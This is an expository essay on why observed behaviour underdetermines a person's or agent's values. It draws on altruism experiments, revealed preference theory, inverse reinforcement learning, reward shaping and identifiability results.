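| Elaine like them (more empathy) | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Felt mostly distress | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Felt mostly empathy | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

When leaving was easy, only 2 of the 11 students with little empathy helped, as we would expect if they wanted relief, compared with 10 of the 11 with more empathy. The groups were small, but chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about twice in a thousand experiments.

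However, leaving the room may not end the distress, because a student who sympathised with Elaine might have expected to go on thinking about her at home. The book chapter *Premature Release of the Prime* reports that Eric Stocks tested this explanation by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Participants with high empathy still tended to help, which supports Batson's hypothesis.

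People might also help for the satisfaction of having helped. In another experiment, Batson's group told participants that they might be able to save someone from shocks, and some then learned that the person would be spared without their help. The mood of participants with high empathy improved about as much as if they had brought the relief about themselves. This counts against the satisfaction of having helped as their motive, but an egoist could answer that they wanted the pleasure of seeing someone else relieved. Further experiments tested that explanation, along with guilt, shame and fear of disapproval, and Batson's group concluded that none accounted for the results.

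Cialdini and colleagues object that ruling out guilt in one experiment and sadness in another does not rule out egoism, because different selfish motives may operate in different situations. They also propose a motive they call oneness, the sense that part of oneself is located in the other person. In their first study, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative had just been evicted, and chose how much help to offer. The options ranged from no help, through an apartment guide, to increasingly generous offers of a place to stay. In this and two further studies, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account.

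These students only imagined helping, whereas Elaine's observers expected real shocks. It is also doubtful that oneness makes help selfish. Cialdini and colleagues stress that people do not confuse their bodies or situations with anyone else's, so a student who offers her evicted sister a bed knows that her sister is the one who needs it. If feeling at one with her sister partly means caring what happens to her, a measure of oneness may measure the same concern that Batson has in mind.

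Brunero (2002) recounts in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* that Sober and Wilson thought psychology could not prove that altruism exists, because someone can always invent another internal reward. Batson complained that experiments had already excluded the rewards they suggested. Stich (2013), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, still thought it far from clear that altruism exists.

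Batson's results make the simple wish for relief a poor explanation of why sympathetic people help, and an egoistic explanation becomes less credible each time its defenders have to replace it. But the results do not exclude a mixture of selfish motives, and they concern one-off help to strangers, not years of parental care. A weaker hedonist claim is better supported: people want pleasure for its own sake, and some apparently selfless acts, such as those of the distressed students who could not leave, probably aim at relief.

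### Genes, reward systems and persons

In the chapter "God's Utility Function" of *River Out of Eden* (1995), Richard Dawkins imagines an engineer who examines living things to work out what their designer was trying to maximise. Cheetahs seem designed to kill antelopes and antelopes to starve cheetahs, as if they had rival designers. Both designs make sense if the quantity maximised is the survival of DNA, because speed helps cheetahs catch antelopes and helps antelopes escape, so each animal's DNA survives.

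Nobody designed the cheetah, so this utility function describes what selection tends to increase. It ranks outcomes differently from the way a person does. For example, a couple may want sex but no more children. Ranked by expected descendants, unprotected sex comes first, and protected sex is no better than abstinence. Ranked by immediate pleasure, both kinds of sex may be about equal and well above abstinence. Ranked by the couple's own plans, protected sex comes first and unprotected sex last. An observer could write down a utility function for each ranking and ask which one is really the couple's.

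Keith Stanovich argued in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that people should side with their own goals against those of their genes. He adapted a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which someone who wants to spend centuries frozen builds a robot to keep the freezer safe. The builder cannot foresee every danger, so the robot needs general goals and the ability to make plans. It may then find plans that serve its own goals and not the builder's. Stanovich compared genes to the builder and people to the robot. A honeybee that dies in stinging an intruder serves its genes at its own expense, but a human being can notice such a conflict and refuse to make the sacrifice.

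The comparison is misleading in one respect, because genes, unlike the sleeper, don't want anything. Saying that genes have a goal is shorthand for saying that some genes had effects that led to more copies of them. Genes in the same body can also be selected for opposing effects. In mice, only the copy of one growth-promoting gene inherited from the father is active, while the mother's copy of another gene counteracts it. If an animal's genes promote both larger and smaller offspring, the animal can't have a single genetic utility function.

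The conflict between a person's reward system and their considered judgement is more serious, because both are part of the same mind and affect the person's behaviour. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish he did not. Stanovich attributes many such conflicts to fast, automatic processes that often serve genetic goals, and thinks slower, analytic thinking is better suited to the goals of the whole person. But he warns that people also absorb goals from their culture that spread without benefiting the people who hold them, so reflecting on a goal does not by itself make it authentic.

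The smoker can still have terminal values. He may want both nicotine's effects and a long life for their own sake, and want to be rid of the craving as a means to living longer. But the case casts doubt on the assumption that one utility function describes him. If the craving governs what he does at a party and reflection governs what he does at the doctor's, a statement about what "he" values is incomplete until someone says which system it describes. This problem is distinct from the gap between wanting and liking, since a person can both want and like a cigarette while judging that they should not have it.

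### Ends that began as means

A person's values can also change during their life. A motive may not seem terminal if it used to be a means to something else, or if it later disappears.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued instead that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but become independent of them, as a grown tree no longer feeds on its seed. One of his examples is a former sailor who went to sea only to earn a living but now, as a rich banker, longs for the sea. Another is a mother who did not want her baby and at first looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. With practice she comes to enjoy caring for the child, and she continues when her original reasons no longer matter.

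Not all of Allport's cases show a new terminal value. He also cited rats that kept scratching their ears after an irritation had gone, which may just be habit. Habit is a less plausible explanation of the banker's longing for the sea, since he is nowhere near a ship. But he may miss the company or the excitement rather than the sea itself, and the mother may now look after her child for the joy it brings her. Allport showed how the reasons for an activity can change, but the new reason may also be instrumental.

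Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* explains how a person could choose a terminal value for a reason. In his example, Kate, a teenager with no idea what to do with her life, wants a career to aim at. She decides to become a surgeon and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original aim of finding a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends.

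Schmidtz argues that the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it, so Kate can take up surgery in order to have a career without surgery being merely a means to having one. If she wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to become one if she stopped caring about prestige. But once she has settled on surgery, she has achieved her teenage goal of finding a career, and her interest in surgery continues without that goal. She may still value having a career, much as Schmidtz values his car when it is safely parked, but she is no longer trying to get one.

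Schmidtz gives a similar example from his own work. A person might cultivate a love of writing because universities hire people who write. If that love could never become more than a career move, the person would have to stop wanting to write on retiring. Schmidtz finds it implausible that there is no chance of the desire continuing. He accepts that whether it does in a given case is an empirical question, and that some people go on pursuing their careers only for money. He also thinks people simply find themselves with certain ends, such as survival and being good at what they do, and can use these to judge the ends they adopt.

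His distinction also applies to evolved motives. The causes that gave parents their love can differ from the object of that love, just as Kate's reasons for choosing surgery can differ from her reasons for practising it, although selection itself had no reasons. Evolution may not be the whole cause either. In the later paper, Stich argues that evolution alone may be unable to explain altruism, even if altruism is real. A child who learned to help because adults insisted on it might, like Allport's mother, come to care about the people helped.

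A terminal value therefore only has to be something the person wants for its own sake at the time, and need not be inborn or permanent. But the possibility of change undermines the idea of a single utility function that holds for a whole life. An observer who watched Allport's mother in the first month might correctly conclude that she would leave the baby with strangers if the neighbours and the law allowed it, but be wrong about her a year later.

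## Why observed choices do not fix a utility function

Allport's mother would mislead an observer because her values changed. But even if a person's values never changed and an observer saw every choice they made, the choices would not determine one utility function, because other combinations of values, beliefs and ways of deciding would lead to the same acts. Some of these combinations would also lead to the same acts in any new situation, so confusing them would not make predictions wrong. Others would lead to very different acts as soon as circumstances changed.

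### What revealed preference theory delivers

Paul Samuelson developed revealed preference theory from 1938 onwards to study consumers without speculating about their minds. A shopper who buys two loaves, when the same money would have bought a loaf and a pint of milk, reveals a preference for the two loaves. If the shopper later buys the loaf and the milk although two loaves would have been cheaper, the purchases conflict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases contains no such conflict, directly or through a chain of other purchases, some utility function fits them all.

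A utility function inferred from choices without risk only ranks the options. If it gives three baskets of food the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the numbers 1, 10 and 1,000 fit the choices just as well. Choices between gambles also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Someone who is indifferent between a small meal and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of a feast and a 60 per cent chance of nothing puts the utility of the small meal 40 per cent of the way from nothing to the feast. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that sufficiently consistent choices of this kind determine a utility function except for its zero and its unit.

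These results assume that the observer knows which options the chooser was aware of and what the chooser expected from each, that the chooser's tastes are stable, and that the chooser picks the best option. The last assumption can fail badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. For example, a beginner at chess may overlook a checkmate despite wanting to win.

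### Trading beliefs for values

In his dispute with Perplexed over the hitchhiker, Barta used the example of someone who reaches for an apple instead of an orange. This person may prefer apples and be certain of getting whichever fruit they reach for, or they may like both equally but think the apple is easier to get. If the apple is worth 2, the orange is worth 1, and both are within reach, the expected utilities are 2 and 1. If each is worth 1 but they have only a 50 per cent chance of getting the orange, the expected utilities are 1 and 0.5. Preference and probability can also both contribute. If the apple is worth 1.5, the orange is worth 1, and they have a 75 per cent chance of getting the orange, the expected utilities are 1.5 and 0.75. In all three cases, reaching for the apple has twice the expected utility of reaching for the orange.

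The same trade is possible whenever an outcome's value can depend on the state of the world. Suppose a person gives state s the probability P(s) and gets utility U(s, x) from result x in that state. Choose any positive number k(s) for each state, and let

U′(s, x) = k(s) × U(s, x)

P′(s) = [P(s) / k(s)] / Z

where Z is the sum of P(s)/k(s) over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When the person multiplies probability by utility, the factors k(s) cancel, and every option's expected utility is simply divided by Z. The ranking of the options stays the same, and so does every choice.

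In a 1971 letter to the statistician Leonard Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a case where this matters. A man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation, and money would mean less to him without her. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and a pound is worth twice as much to him if she lives. He would then risk up to £20 to win £10 on a bet that she will live. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he puts her chance of survival at 2/3.

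More evidence about the operation would not expose the mistake. Suppose a scan gives a result that is twice as likely if she is going to live. The husband's odds on her survival go from 1 to 1 up to 2 to 1, while the odds the observer attributes to him go from 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1. Both calculations imply that he would now risk up to £40 to win £10. Economists call utilities like the husband's state-dependent. Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni looked for evidence beyond such bets, including what people do when they can influence which state occurs.

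### From single choices to courses of action

In most behaviour, one act affects what a person can do next. Economists and computer scientists model such sequences of acts with a set of states, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step and a discount factor, γ. A reward that comes n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means estimating the reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of the environment and of how the agent chooses.

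Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, the method economists developed for the same purpose. Researchers in both fields estimate rewards because a record of what people do in each state may not predict what they will do under new conditions. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Researchers therefore estimated what Danish drivers want from their cars and used the estimates to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

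Such simulations are useful only if the estimated rewards still predict behaviour after the change, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out all the reward functions under which a given course of behaviour is optimal. One of their aims was to discover what reward function a natural system is optimising. The set always includes the function that gives zero reward for everything, because all behaviour is then equally good. They therefore needed a further rule for choosing from the set, such as preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives. This rule excludes the zero function, but the agent's true reward function may not be the one it selects.

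### Rewards for steps along the way

Some of the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour include rewards for intermediate steps. Engineers add such rewards to help a program learn. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on every lap.

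Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give each state a number, called its potential and written Φ. Then add the discounted change in potential to the reward for every step:

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here R is the original reward and R′ the new one. Over a long course of action, almost all the added terms cancel. Entering a state adds γΦ for that state, and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ, which the discount factor reduces to γΦ. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does, so the extra reward never changes which course of action is best.

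Consider an animal that can search for food, be fed or have offspring, which ends the example. The discount factor is 0.9. Agent A gets a reward of 10 for offspring and nothing for anything else. Agent B has A's rewards plus shaping, with a potential of 9 for being fed and 0 for the other two states. It gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for eating and 10 − 9 = 1 for offspring. Agent C has the same two rewards as B but loses nothing if it goes back to searching:

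| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then eat | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| From fed to offspring | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| From fed back to searching | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| **Total for eating once, then offspring** | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total for eating and searching forever** | 0 | 0 | 42.6 |

A and B act alike, although food makes up nine-tenths of B's total and none of A's. If B returns to searching after a meal, it loses 9, which the discount reduces to 8.1, exactly what it gained by eating. B also gains nothing by staying fed, because it loses 0.9 with each extra step and would lose 9 after discounting if it stayed forever. C does better by eating again and again without having offspring.

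If B's love of food is a proxy for fitness, it could never lead B astray. The cancellation does not depend on the probability that an action leads to a particular state, so it works in any new environment with the same potentials and discount factor. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to a reward function, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the agent choose badly unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. A proxy that leads organisms astray must therefore differ from B's, and an observer can in principle detect the difference by finding an environment in which it affects their choices.

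Human motives seem closer to C's. A couple who enjoy sex with contraception do not feel a loss that cancels the enjoyment when no pregnancy follows. Similarly, Sheffield and Roby's rats kept working for saccharin, though it left them as hungry as before. If sweetness were only a shaping reward on the way to energy, they should have gained nothing overall from drinking it.

Selection could not have removed C's reward function if ancestors never had the option of going back. If a fed animal always went on to have offspring, A, B and C would leave equally many descendants. Before contraception, people who wanted sex and people who wanted descendants could likewise leave equally many.

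B might also be hard to tell from an agent with different expectations. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that gets shaping rewards with one that gets only the original rewards but starts with higher estimates of what its actions are worth. If those initial estimates match the potentials, the two learners make the same updates throughout learning. An animal born liking to be fed could thus learn in the same way as one born expecting good things to come of being fed, so a belief could again explain what looks like a value.

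### Which differences stay hidden

Shaping is only one of the changes that observation can miss. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which reward functions would remain possible after an observer had collected unlimited data of various kinds in one environment:

| What the observer sees | What remains open |
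|---|---|
| An agent that always acts optimally | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| An agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
| Choices between gambles over whole histories | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, the unit of reward, and rewards for steps that cannot be reached |
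| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its utility function than a perfect one. If it nearly always chooses food over water but chooses one kind of food only slightly more often than another, an observer can use these frequencies to infer how large the differences in value are. A perfect agent would choose the better option every time in both cases. The inference works only if the observer knows exactly how the probability of a mistake depends on how much value is lost by making it.

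The second row includes an ambiguity that is more dangerous than shaping. Suppose a hunter is equally likely to catch large or small prey. A reward of 4 for either kind has the same average as 8 for large prey and 0 for small, so the hunter behaves the same way under both. If gathering plants is worth 3, hunting is better in either case. But if the large animals die out, hunting is still worth 4 under the even rewards and 0 under the uneven ones, so a hunter with the uneven rewards should switch to gathering.

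Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily severe. If a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's results, then for any average reward, some reward function that fitted perfectly in the old environment gives the action that average in the new one. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's result. If the hunter's reward can depend only on the decision to hunt, reward cannot be shifted between large and small prey.

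These limits remain in recent work. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers environments with continuous states and actions, such as positions and speeds, whereas earlier results assumed a finite number of each. In a single environment, the agent's behaviour still determines its rewards only up to shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never happen. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with the ambiguity by first estimating the agent's behaviour, then using a least-squares rule to select one of the reward functions that fit it. This gives statisticians a definite function to estimate, but the agent's actual reward function may differ from the one selected.

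*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two other ways to settle on a single answer, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Econometricians commonly assume that one action has a reward of zero in every state. Suppose an observer of agents A and B assumes this about resting, which leaves an animal in the same state. A's reward for resting is always zero, but B loses 0.9 by resting while fed. The observer will therefore attribute A's reward function to both agents and conclude that B does not care about food. The observer can still predict what B will do, since shaping never affects those predictions, but is wrong about what B finds rewarding.

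Other people's behaviour adds a further difficulty. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers an observer who wants to learn one player's rewards from a fixed pair of strategies. It can be impossible to recover the exact rewards, or even to find rewards that would lead to nearly the same responses. The trust game shows why this might happen. If trusters always hold back, their partners never get a favour to repay, so an observer cannot tell grateful partners from ungrateful ones, however long the game goes on.

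### Taking a means for an end

An observer can also mistake the value of an action for a reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied programs that learn from people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, a method also used to train language models. Engineers who use this method usually assume that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues think people often prefer the one with fewer mistakes.

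In one example, two stretches of a journey are each two steps long, and every step has a reward of -1, so each stretch has a total reward of -2. One stretch follows the best route, while the other makes the reward for the whole journey 4 lower than it could have been. Most people would prefer the stretch on the best route, but someone who counted only the reward within each stretch would be indifferent.

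If people compare actions by how large a mistake each one is, their comparisons reveal each action's *advantage*, which is its expected total reward minus that of the best action available. In Yudkowsky's penicillin example, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so their advantages are 0 and −0.6. A program that treated these advantages as rewards would describe the brother as valuing giving penicillin, or at least disliking withholding it, and would leave out his sister's survival.

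Treating advantages as rewards is the formal counterpart of mistaking a means for an end. The mistake does no harm in the environment where the program learned the advantages, provided they are exact. Knox and colleagues show that using advantages as rewards amounts to shaping, with each state's potential equal to the highest total reward the agent can expect from that state. For the animal that searches for food, the potentials are 9 while searching and 10 when fed. The shaped reward is therefore 0 for eating, 0 for having offspring and −1.9 for going back to search. An agent with these rewards needs no foresight, because it can avoid any step that has a negative reward.

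But small errors in the learned rewards can matter a great deal. If the rewards around a loop of steps add up to slightly more than zero, an agent may repeat the loop forever, like the program on the bicycle. Knox and colleagues found that the harm depends on the largest total reward available from such a loop. They recommend that a program take the action with the highest learned advantage at each moment, which avoids adding up the errors.

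Exact numbers would not help if the environment changed. If penicillin began to harm the sister, a brother who values her survival would stop giving it to her. An agent whose reward is the old advantage would continue, because it is rewarded for the act itself, whatever the result. Agent B's shaping reward for food, by contrast, depends on the state B reaches, so B gains nothing from an act that no longer leads to food.

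### Separating values from errors

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns its values into choices, including how often it makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which stands for everything that leads from the person's rewards to their behaviour, including biases and errors. The observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly and looks for a pair that would produce it. For the parent who feeds a hungry child first, such pairs include:

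| Values | Planner |
|---|---|
| The child's welfare matters more than the parent's own | Plans fairly well, with some human biases |
| The exact opposite of those values | Does the opposite of what the first planner would do with the same values |
| Nothing matters | Has fixed responses that ignore values |
| Each act the parent actually performs is worth 1, and all others 0 | Takes whatever has the highest immediate reward |

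Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour if it is paired with a strange enough planner, since a planner with fixed responses produces the same behaviour whatever the values are. Watching the parent in more environments may not help, because each of these pairs can fit the new behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, with no information about the true reward function, any policy for helping the parent could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

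Preferring simpler explanations does little to exclude the strange planners, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the pair. For any pair that fits, one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", produces the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the last two rows can be produced from the behaviour by an equally short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever the person does", so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the original, so it is barely more complex.

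Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than these, because it would have to specify how strong every bias is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair contains information that is not in the behaviour. They conjecture this last step but prove the results about strange and reversed pairs, assuming the programming language can express the short instructions briefly.

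A defender of simplicity can question the conjecture. Human behaviour is so varied that the shortest program that reproduces it may have to represent what people want and how they plan. If so, the strange pairs depend on the real one. A program for the pair that rewards whatever the parent does would have to use the parent's real values and planner to work out what the parent does, and then add an instruction. The real pair would be simpler, though perhaps by very little. This reply assumes, without proof, that brains contain something like a separate set of values. It also does little to exclude the reversed pair, which is only a few symbols longer.

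People constantly infer one another's values and often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, such as that someone who cries out in pain probably dislikes it. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them, combined with enough data, would be enough to infer a person's values.

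This lesson seems right. The proof shows that behaviour and simplicity cannot make one description of the parent more credible than another, but not that all descriptions are equally credible. Barta's appeal to Occam's razor in favour of a decision rule has the same weakness.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

All these results concern an observer trying to find the right utility function among many. Some critics think that people have no such function. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on a rationality forum, Kaj Sotala argues that utility functions suit artificial agents, whose designers want predictable behaviour and stable preferences, but are misleading when applied to people. He quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's complaint that theories of this kind treat utilities as static and leave out how people deliberate, including their hesitation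 and distress.

As an alternative, Sotala describes decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible consequences of their options, and each consequence they consider pushes them towards one option or another. They choose when the balance passes a threshold. Suppose option A pays 200 in one event and −200 in another, while option B pays −500 in the first and 500 in the second. If the first event has a probability of 0.6, A has an expected value of 40 and B has one of −100, so someone who maximised expected value would always choose A.

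In a simple version of the theory, 60 per cent of the person's thoughts are about the first event, which favours A by 700, and 40 per cent are about the second, which favours B by 700. Someone in a hurry who acts on a single thought chooses A 60 per cent of the time. Someone who waits until one option is two thoughts ahead chooses A about 69 per cent of the time, and someone who waits for a lead of three chooses A about 77 per cent of the time. An observer who saw only the hurried choices and did not know about the time pressure might conclude that the person was nearly indifferent.

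This example is stronger evidence against reading utilities directly from choices than against the existence of utilities. The payoffs are the same however long the person thinks, and one could treat the wandering attention as part of the planner. Sotala recognises this limit, and suspects that real people are further from the classical model than decision field theory allows. He thinks the theory is wrong to assume that an outcome would always be worth the same to a person who reached it. Rayo and Becker's shifting benchmark is one way this assumption could fail.

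One commenter wondered why, if people have no utility functions, nobody gets rich by exploiting them. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear and a pear to an apple should pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. The commenter answered that people turn down clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. The lack of exploitation is therefore only weak evidence that preferences are consistent.

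Another commenter defended utility functions by pointing to their success in economics, where simple models correctly predict, for example, that people buy less of something when its price rises. Sotala agreed that the models can be useful simplifications. But this prediction is poor evidence that people maximise utility. As Gary Becker pointed out in 1962, shoppers who chose at random would also buy less of a good when its price rose, because the same money would buy less of it. If a shopper with £20 spends a random share of it on bread, the average purchase is 10 loaves when a loaf costs £1 and 5 when it costs £2.

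A useful utility function has to be compact enough to apply to choices the observer has not yet seen. The function in the last row of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs fits any behaviour, but it predicts nothing the observer did not already know. The fact that something determines what people do therefore does not show that everyone has a useful utility function. If the mind consists of specialised modules, as Vromen suggested it might, a parent may have such a function for grocery shopping but not for choosing between a job and the care of a sick child.

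## What further evidence narrows the candidates

When several utility functions fit an agent's behaviour equally well, an observer can look for a situation in which they would lead to different acts. The observer can also use other evidence, such as the conditions in which the agent's ancestors lived, what the agent believes, or how its designers trained it. Such evidence can rule out many candidates, but using it requires further assumptions.

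### The same rewards in different environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two reasons why an observer may fail to identify a reward function. The first is that two functions may differ only in their units. Four places with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as places with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the two functions can be treated as the same. The second is that functions that lead to different behaviour in other environments may lead to the same behaviour in the one the observer chose. A rat that always takes the shortest route to a place x may care only about x, or may also like a place y that lies on the way.

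The experimenter can settle this by adding walls to the maze. Suppose x is now 11 steps away and y is only 4, in another direction, and the rat goes to y. If the rat's discount factor is 0.8 per step and it gets the reward on arrival, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much to it as x, or about 21 per cent.

Amin and Singh tested the idea on a simulated grid of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The observer could put up walls, watch the agent's routes and then estimate the reward of every square. With one maze, the largest error for any square averaged more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and estimation rule they tried. With 25 random mazes, this error averaged 0.97 at best. When the observer picked each new maze to exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the average fell to 0.27.

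An experimenter who could decide where every action leads would need about 21 experiments to estimate an agent's rewards for 100 places with a precision of 1 per cent. The experimenter first pairs up the places and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other, which halves the contenders for the best place each time. The same procedure finds the worst place. In each remaining place, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst places, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. These experiments could not rule out the function that gives every place the same reward, so Amin and Singh exclude it by assumption.

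Their rewards depend only on where the agent is. Rewards for intermediate steps are harder to detect, as agents A and B showed in the example of potential-based shaping. A gets 10 for offspring, B gets 8.1 for eating and 1 for offspring, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the whole plan is worth 9 to both. If both can instead take a shelter worth 6, which ends the example, they still choose to eat. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, perhaps because predators make it doubtful that either will survive to get a later reward, A's plan is worth only 5 and it takes the shelter. B's plan is worth 8.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 8.6, so B still eats. The test works only if the danger doesn't change B's rewards. If B's reward for eating fell to 4.5, the amount that shaping requires at the new discount factor, its plan would be worth 5 and B would take the shelter too.

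Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what a second discount factor adds in general. They considered an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Let π(a|s) be how often it takes action a in state s, and let λ measure how random its choices are. For any numbers v(s) that an observer cares to assign to the states, the reward function

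f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, and v(s) is then the long-run value of each state. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find. The agent's choice frequencies supply only 40 independent numbers, because they must add up to 1 in each state, so 10 remain free.

A second agent with the same rewards and a different discount factor has its own 10 unknown values. But the formula must give the same 50 rewards for both agents, so there are 50 equations with 20 unknowns. If the actions' results vary enough, only a constant remains undetermined. In a simulation of this size, Cao and colleagues first used one agent with a discount factor of 0.95. Their program found rewards that reproduced the agent's behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added an agent with a discount factor of 0.25, the program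 recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than with one agent.

The observer can also use the extra equations to test the model. Any behaviour of a single agent of this kind fits some reward function, so watching one agent can never show that the model is mistaken. But if no single reward function fits two agents, then they want different things or at least one of them does not choose in the way the model assumes.

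Observers can also identify the rewards by changing the results of actions if, as Cao and colleagues assume, the same act in the same state always carries the same reward. But if B's reward for eating depends on becoming fed, that reward changes with the chance that eating succeeds, and B remains indistinguishable from A. Observers therefore have to decide what rewards depend on before they can know whether a new environment will help.

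*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test of whether two environments differ enough. The test uses only the discount factors and the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, so an observer can apply it before watching anyone. With 18 states, two agents have 36 unknown values, and the equations must determine 35 of them. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 randomly generated pairs of environments, and all met this condition. They warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities can make the test misleading, and they give a margin of safety for such errors.

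No number of agents is enough to identify a utility function if the state includes something that none of them can influence. An animal's love of sunshine will not affect its behaviour if it can neither change the weather nor get away from it. In a gambling experiment or a maze, it will make the same choices as an otherwise identical animal that doesn't love sunshine. People can likewise care about the past, or about distant strangers they cannot help, and their behaviour may not reveal it.

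Such hidden values do not always matter for prediction. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where wind they could not affect pushed them off course. After watching four agents in places with different winds, an observer still could not identify the rewards, but could predict the best behaviour under a new pattern of wind. In a model of a company with fluctuating productivity, the company's choices alone did not identify the rewards, but Rolland and colleagues recovered them exactly by assuming that they depended only on sales, capital and investment.

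All these methods also assume that the observer knows how the agents choose, so they do nothing to exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner.

### What ancestors needed

In *Quantitative Ethology* (1981), David McFarland and Alasdair Houston distinguished the environment's cost function, which describes how each state and activity affects an animal's fitness, from the animal's own function, which is whatever its behaviour optimises. They expected the two to match in a perfectly adapted animal and to differ in one whose environment had changed.

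In Rayo and Robson's model, the two differ even without such a change, because the fat-storing animal's taste for 10 is not part of fitness. A biologist who measured how fat affects survival would learn the environment's function and could predict the animal's choice from it, but would still have to work out what the animal wanted.

Knowledge of selection is more useful as a source of prior probabilities. An observer can work out how each candidate utility function would have made the animal's ancestors behave, which in effect adds the ancestral environment to those already observed. In the earlier example, an animal that assigned too high a utility to a large meal averaged 0.9 offspring, while its rivals averaged 1. If the two types were equally common at first, the rivals would outnumber it by about eight to one after 20 generations. The observer can therefore treat such a utility function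 as unlikely before seeing the animal choose.

Observing behaviour can narrow the candidates only if they would have led to different behaviour, so it cannot separate a desire for sex from a desire for descendants where both would have led to the same behaviour. An observer may still favour one on other grounds, for example because a brain can detect sex more easily than it can estimate the number of descendants.

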